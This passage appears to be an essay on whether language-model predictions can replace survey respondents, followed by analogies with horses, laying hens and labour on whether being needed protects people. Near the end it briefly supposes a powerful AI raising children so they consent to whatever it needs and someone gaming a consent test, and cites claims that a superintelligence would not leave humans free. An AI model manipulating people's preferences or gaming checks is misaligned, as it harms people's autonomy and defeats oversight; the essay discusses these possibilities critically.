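Before sending out a survey, a researcher may want to check that people who say they have no children don't get a question about their children's school. Any plausible set of answers will reveal a mistake in this routing, so the goal is output-only and a model can supply the answers. Rothschild and colleagues consider such testing much less risky than replacing respondents.

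A model is less useful for finding questions that confuse people. If nearly every twin correctly answers a question about what the First Amendment guarantees, the twins may also correctly interpret a question that half the public would misunderstand.

If a researcher wants to know what people think, a model's answer is a prediction that only people's own answers can confirm or refute. Rothschild and colleagues call it an approximation of what a person might say and "not a direct observation of human expression".

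Some surveys also exist to give people a say, and even a perfect prediction wouldn't do that. Elections serve the same purpose, so few countries would cancel them even if a model could forecast every vote correctly.

### Correcting the model with a smaller human sample

Predictions can still replace some respondents. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses a large number of model answers and a small number of human ones. The model answers for both the people in the human sample and a much larger group whom nobody interviews. Then

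estimate = mean model answer in the large group + mean of (human answer − model answer) in the human sample.

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a new tram line. A language model predicts 62 per cent support from short descriptions of 100,000 residents. The city also interviews 500 residents and finds that 48 per cent are in favour. The model predicted 60 per cent for the same 500, which is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 12 = 50 per cent. This is 2 points above the interview result because the model, using the descriptions, predicted slightly less support among the 500 than among residents in general.

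The correction removes the model's average error however large it is. What remains is random error, with

variance of the estimate = (variance of model answers ÷ N) + (variance of the differences ÷ n),

where N is the size of the large group and n is the number of people interviewed. When N is very large, the first term almost vanishes. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people has a variance of V/1,000, where V is the variance of people's answers. If the differences have half that variance, 500 people give (V/2)/500, which is also V/1,000. The model has replaced 500 respondents without any loss of precision.

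For this to happen in the tram example, the model has to predict about 86 per cent of residents' individual answers correctly. If it got only 70 per cent right, the differences would vary more than the answers themselves, and the city would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (model mean in the large group − model mean in the human sample).

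Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary survey. The best value in between depends on the data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that with the best λ and a very large N, the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between human and model answers.

| Correlation between human and model answers | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
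|---|---|
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.71 | About 500 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 20 |

At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, a model would replace only 40 people in 1,000. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census data as the large group. Statistical models trained on earlier survey data made the surveys as precise as ones with 7 to 12 per cent more people. Language models helped less, but they can predict answers to questions nobody has asked before.

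The method rests on several assumptions.

- The human sample and the large group represent the same population, if necessary after weighting.
- The model works the same way for both groups and hasn't learned from the human answers that researchers use to correct it. Otherwise it would look more accurate in the sample than it is elsewhere.
- The respondents are people, and they answer honestly. Mother Jones reports that the political scientist Sean Westwood built AI bots that evaded the tools researchers use to catch fake respondents.

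The method also doesn't fix an unrepresentative human sample. If tram supporters are more likely to hang up on interviewers, the correction will be wrong too.

Interviewing fewer people may not save money. At the prices assumed above, 1,000 interviews cost the city $250 per question. Replacing half of them with 100,000 model answers raises the total to $375, with $125 for the people and $250 for the model. With 10,000 model answers, the total falls to about $150, and the result is as precise as interviewing roughly 910 people. Longer descriptions might improve the predictions, but at 10 cents an answer, 10,000 answers would cost $1,000. No city has the answers to 500 personal questions from residents it has never interviewed, either.

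### Why some people are still needed

Collecting more model answers reduces the first term of the variance but can't reveal the model's average error. Estimates from Pew's thousands of twins were off by 12 points on average. When opinion is evenly split, estimates from a random sample of ten people are off by about as much. Peng and colleagues found in a similar calculation that the twins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten people.

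Even a perfect model would need checking, because nobody would otherwise know it was perfect. If a model correctly predicts the answers of 20 randomly chosen people, it could still be wrong about up to 14 per cent of the population, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 correct predictions, that limit falls to 1 per cent.

Researchers could skip new interviews for a particular question if they already knew, from earlier comparisons with people, how large the model's errors were on similar questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and model answers to predict how hard the model's answers to a new question will be to correct. Researchers can then decide how many people to interview without running a pilot survey first.

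### What would justify replacing more people

Companies that test products have a good reason to go further in replacing respondents with language models. A toothpaste maker with ten ideas may only want to drop the worst five, so it can tolerate errors that leave the ranking roughly intact. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that compared a language model's answers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal-care products. The model reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of human surveys.

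That result is much better than Pew's, but the task was easier, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) notes that the model didn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region and ethnicity. The human respondents also said only what they would buy, which may differ from what they do buy.

Advocates of replacement can also point out that human surveys have errors. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared both methods with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the winning margin was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of human polls. Verasight sells human surveys and presents this as a defeat for synthetic ones, but some clients would accept about 2 more points of error for a large enough saving. Elections are a favourable case for models, though, because so much data on voting already exists.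 Anyone building a synthetic poll could also use the human polls, which might not be available if everybody stopped interviewing people.

To match a random sample of 1,000 people on evenly split questions, a model would need an average error of about 1.3 points, roughly a tenth of the error Pew found. To show that a model had reached this level, researchers would have to compare it with people on questions about events after its training, and report results for small groups separately. The model should also beat a simple prediction from demographic data, a test that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes. Accuracy on questions about toothpaste wouldn't be evidence of accuracy on questions about immigration, because researchers have to establish validity for each application, as *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues.

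Such a record would go out of date as opinions changed, so pollsters would have to keep asking some people. A check with 200 people would very probably expose a 12-point error like the one in Trump's approval rating, but would usually miss a 3-point error.

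## Horses and laying hens: being needed and being well treated

Pollsters will still need some people, but being needed doesn't guarantee being treated well. Farm animals have a longer history of being needed. Engines replaced horses for pulling loads within about 50 years, but keeping hens is still the cheapest way for farmers to get eggs.

### How tractors replaced horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by 88 per cent between 1915 and 1960, from 26.5 million to 3.1 million (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Few people in 1900 would have expected this, because the number had grown sixfold since 1840, even though railways had replaced stagecoaches.

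Tractors worked faster than horses and mules and cost less. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study from the American South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Small cotton and tobacco farms that couldn't afford a tractor kept their animals longest, mostly for light work such as planting. By 1956, about two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. Between 1948 and 1958, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food, mostly for cats and dogs, equalled about 40 per cent of the decline in their numbers on farms.

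A farmer with a field to plough has an output-only goal, since the crop grows equally well whatever pulls the plough. Riders and racegoers want the horse itself, so a motorcycle could not replace the horses in the Kentucky Derby, even though it is faster. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) notes that Americans now use horses mostly for sport, recreation and therapy.

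These uses have kept horses numerous, though far below their peak. The latest national figure, in the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study*, is 6.65 million. Since the human population more than tripled after 1915, the country has gone from one horse or mule for every four people to one horse for every 50. The recovery has also partly reversed, because the council's estimate for 2003 was 9.2 million. (Government censuses give lower figures because they miss many horses kept for pleasure.)

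The demand for horses also didn't save the animals that had lost their work. Breeders registered 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, but racing stables had no use for old plough mules.

### Leontief's comparison and the reply to it

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in a 1983 book chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He was answering the common view that workers who lose their jobs to machines will always find others. Horses that lost their jobs in transport and farming didn't find other work, and Leontief saw no general reason why people must find it.

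He also explained why accepting lower wages would help only for a time. Suppose a team of horses ploughs 2 acres a day and eats $2 worth of oats, so ploughing an acre costs $1. If a tractor ploughs an acre for 80 cents, the farmer could keep the horses competitive by cutting their oats to $1.50 a day. But the team can't work on less than $1 worth of oats a day, or 50 cents an acre, so it can't compete once tractors plough an acre for 40 cents. Leontief thought machines could improve without limit, but people would tolerate only small wage cuts.

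Statistics can hide this process. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that output per horse rises if a constant harvest is divided by a falling number of horses. If a district still harvests 1,000 tonnes after going from 100 horses to 10, its output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, although tractors now do most of the work. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't show that workers are becoming harder to replace.

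The best-known reply is *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* by the economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015). They concede that people's endless wants don't guarantee jobs, since demand for transport grew enormously without helping horses. But they point out that people, unlike horses, own property, so they can have an income without working. People can also vote and revolt. They are also the customers, and some of what they want is the company or skill of other people.

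Brynjolfsson and McAfee are a little unfair when they write that Leontief missed important differences of this kind. He wrote in a 1979 article that human beings "are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he added that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have paid to put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture. He favoured shorter working hours and payments to top up wages.

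So both sides agree that people have means of protecting themselves that horses lacked. How well these work depends on who has them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of all wealth. A worker without savings would have to rely on other people's spending or on politics. Voters can share out income from property, as in Alaska, where the state pays most residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2014 the dividend was only $1,884 each.

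Of these protections, only the demand for human company depends on being useful. A horse that owned its field and could defend its ownership in court could have lived well without working.

### What being needed did for hens

The red junglefowl, the chicken's main ancestor, lays 4 to 6 eggs a year in the wild, according to Kittelsen, Gretarsson and colleagues (2021), in *Keel bone fractures are more prevalent in White Leghorn hens*. A hen bred for laying produced 83 a year around 1900, and a modern hen lays nearly 350 by 75 weeks of age. The average American hen lays slightly fewer, about 300 a year, based on the March rate of 82.3 eggs a day per 100 hens given in The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026).

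Farmers wanted this change because a hen eats whether or not she lays. *The Impact of Probiotic Bacillus subtilis on Injurious Behavior in Laying Hens* gives typical figures of 310 eggs a year and 110 grams of feed a day, which is about 130 grams of feed per egg. A bird that ate half as much but laid 5 eggs a year would need 4 kilograms per egg.

The United States had 380 million laying hens on 1 August, more than one per person, according to USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026). About five in six lay eggs for people to eat, and the others lay eggs for hatching. American egg farms lost 151.2 million hens to bird flu between February 2022 and April 2026, but farmers have been rebuilding the flock because people still want eggs. This demand maintains the number of hens but doesn't protect any particular hen. It doesn't protect males either, and hatcheries kill most male chicks of laying breeds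 soon after hatching.

Cages show how little room a hen needs to be useful. The American egg industry's guidelines for conventional cages allow each bird 67 to 86 square inches, which is less than a sheet of letter paper. Farmers may crowd hens even when crowding makes each hen lay less. Suppose a cage holds six hens that lay 300 eggs each a year, eggs sell for 10 cents, and a hen costs $12 a year to feed. The eggs bring in $180 and the feed costs $72, leaving $108. With eight hens that lay only 270 eggs each, the eggs bring in $216 and the feed costs $96, leaving $120. A farmer who wants the most profit per cage, rather than the healthiest hens, will therefore choose the crowded cage.

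On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use hens to support their claim that a superintelligence with a use for humans still wouldn't leave them free and well. They say that factory farms keep hens in terrible conditions because their executives care mainly about the number of eggs. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. Even farmers who have a more personal relationship with their cattle don't let the animals choose their own mates. Anyone who can meet a goal only by using some creature thus has a reason to produce whichever version of it takes the fewest resources, and those creatures may be numerous, altered and confined.

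The need may also be temporary. Yudkowsky and Soares mention companies trying to make beef without cows, and expect there would be far fewer cows if people were better at this. Cheap eggs made without hens would put hens in the position of horses in 1915, except that fewer people want hens as companions.

A farmer who depends on hens has good reason to give them food, water and vaccines, since a dead hen lays no eggs, but that dependence gives him no reason to provide care that costs more than it earns. Broken bones are a likely example, because a hen with a cracked keel, or breastbone, can go on laying. Kittelsen and colleagues examined birds raised in the same building and found keel fractures in 9 of 13 hens from a laying breed, but only 4 of 40 junglefowl hens and none of 63 roosters. This small pilot study can't show which effect of breeding was responsible. But other researchers have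 found no keel fractures in hens given hormones to stop them laying, so egg production probably contributes.

### How people improved the hens' conditions

Pressure to treat hens better came from people who wanted something besides eggs. European consumers objected to caged production, and the European Union banned cages without furnishings from January 2012, according to *Comparison of Behavioral Time Budget and Welfare Indicators*. Farmers can still use furnished cages, which have perches and a nest and give each hen at least 750 square centimetres, up from 550 in the old cages. In 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. By May 2026 about 48 per cent of American laying hens were cage-free, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*.

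If 30 per cent of shoppers will pay extra for cage-free eggs, farmers have a reason to take about 30 per cent of their hens out of cages. A law can free the rest, including those whose eggs go into cakes and mayonnaise for buyers who never think about cages. The hens' usefulness gave them no influence over the outcome. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, somebody with money or votes has to care about the birds.

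### Meeting person-involving goals at the lowest cost

Person-involving goals are like the demand for eggs because machines alone can't meet them. But whoever pursues such a goal with as few resources as possible will still economize on anything the goal doesn't specify, which may include how many people take part, how they live and who they are.

A goal that requires people to take part may need only a few of them, and it doesn't guarantee that they are treated well. A football match between two villages needs 22 players, however many people live there. If the goal is only that villagers play, the organiser could force them to, or move better athletes into the villages the week before. Roman audiences wanted to watch men fight, so no machine could have replaced the gladiators, but many gladiators were slaves or prisoners of war.

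Meeting a demand for authentic goods can require even fewer people. A collector who wants Rembrandts needs nothing from anyone alive today. A shopper who wants a hand-knotted rug needs a weaver, but a rug knotted by a child in debt bondage is just as handmade as one knotted by a well-paid adult, and may be cheaper. That is why some campaigners set up a separate label for rugs made without child labour. Only a friend can write a letter from that friend, and if the reader wants to know what her friend really thinks, the letter can't be written under threat.

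Goals that require human data give people a different kind of protection, because mistreatment can spoil the data. Someone who wants to know what the people of a town normally eat can't find out by locking them up and feeding them rations. Similarly, a biologist who studied only captive junglefowl would badly misjudge how many eggs wild ones lay. Kittelsen and colleagues cite a report that captive hens lay two eggs a week from April to August, or around 40 in all, compared with the 4 to 6 a year that wild hens lay.

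But the researcher in the town needs to leave only a sample of people undisturbed. She could watch them through hidden cameras without asking permission. And if they normally go hungry, feeding them would spoil her data too.

| Goal | How many people does it need? | Do they have to be free? | Could other people replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A match between two villages | 22 | No | Yes, if they move to the villages |
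| A hand-knotted rug | One or a few | No | Yes |
| A sincere letter from a friend | One | Free to write what she thinks | No |
| A record of what a town normally eats | About 1,000 | Free to eat as usual, but they needn't have agreed to take part | Only by a similar sample |

Unlike hens, people who are needed can bargain. A star singer can refuse to go on stage until the promoter pays her more. But bargaining works only if the other side can't use force instead. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, landowners badly needed workers. In England, wages eventually rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords in later centuries tied peasants to the land instead. Historians disagree about the causes, but a shortage of workers evidently didn't determine whether they would be free.

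### When the goal requires consent

Some goals do rule out force. If an audience wants to see actors who have chosen to perform, a theatre can't satisfy it by forcing prisoners to perform. Nor can anyone be forced to play a game in Suits's sense, because he defined playing as voluntary. Such a goal protects participants from coercion, but it doesn't require many of them or guarantee anything for everyone else.

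It also has to distinguish a free choice from something that only looks like one. Suppose the theatre's owner counts a performance as voluntary if every actor has signed a contract. An actress who can earn $100 a day elsewhere will sign for slightly more than that. If the owner buys the town's other theatres and closes them, her best alternative may be a job that pays $40, and she will sign for $41. If closing the theatres costs him $10 a day per actor, he saves about $50 a day on her, and he still counts the performance as voluntary.

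The owner could also get signatures easily by hiding the worst terms on page 30, or by hiring only people who never refuse anything. An AI with enough time and power could raise children to want whatever it needed them to agree to. Such people might sincerely say yes, so even an honest interview wouldn't reveal the problem.

A better test would ask what happens to people who refuse, whether they can change their minds later, and who decided what their alternatives would be. Each question rules out some of the easy methods. But somebody who cares only about passing the test can look for a way around it, such as paying a few people to refuse so that refusal looks safe. Somebody who wants the actors to have a real choice has a reason to fix such gaps when he finds them.

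Egg buyers have a similar difficulty with labels. A shopper who wants hens to live well usually can't visit the farm, so she buys eggs marked "cage-free". The label means that the hens weren't kept in cages, but it doesn't cover the effects of breeding on their bones. Kittelsen and colleagues cite research in which up to 97 per cent of the hens in some loose-housed flocks had keel fractures by the end of laying.
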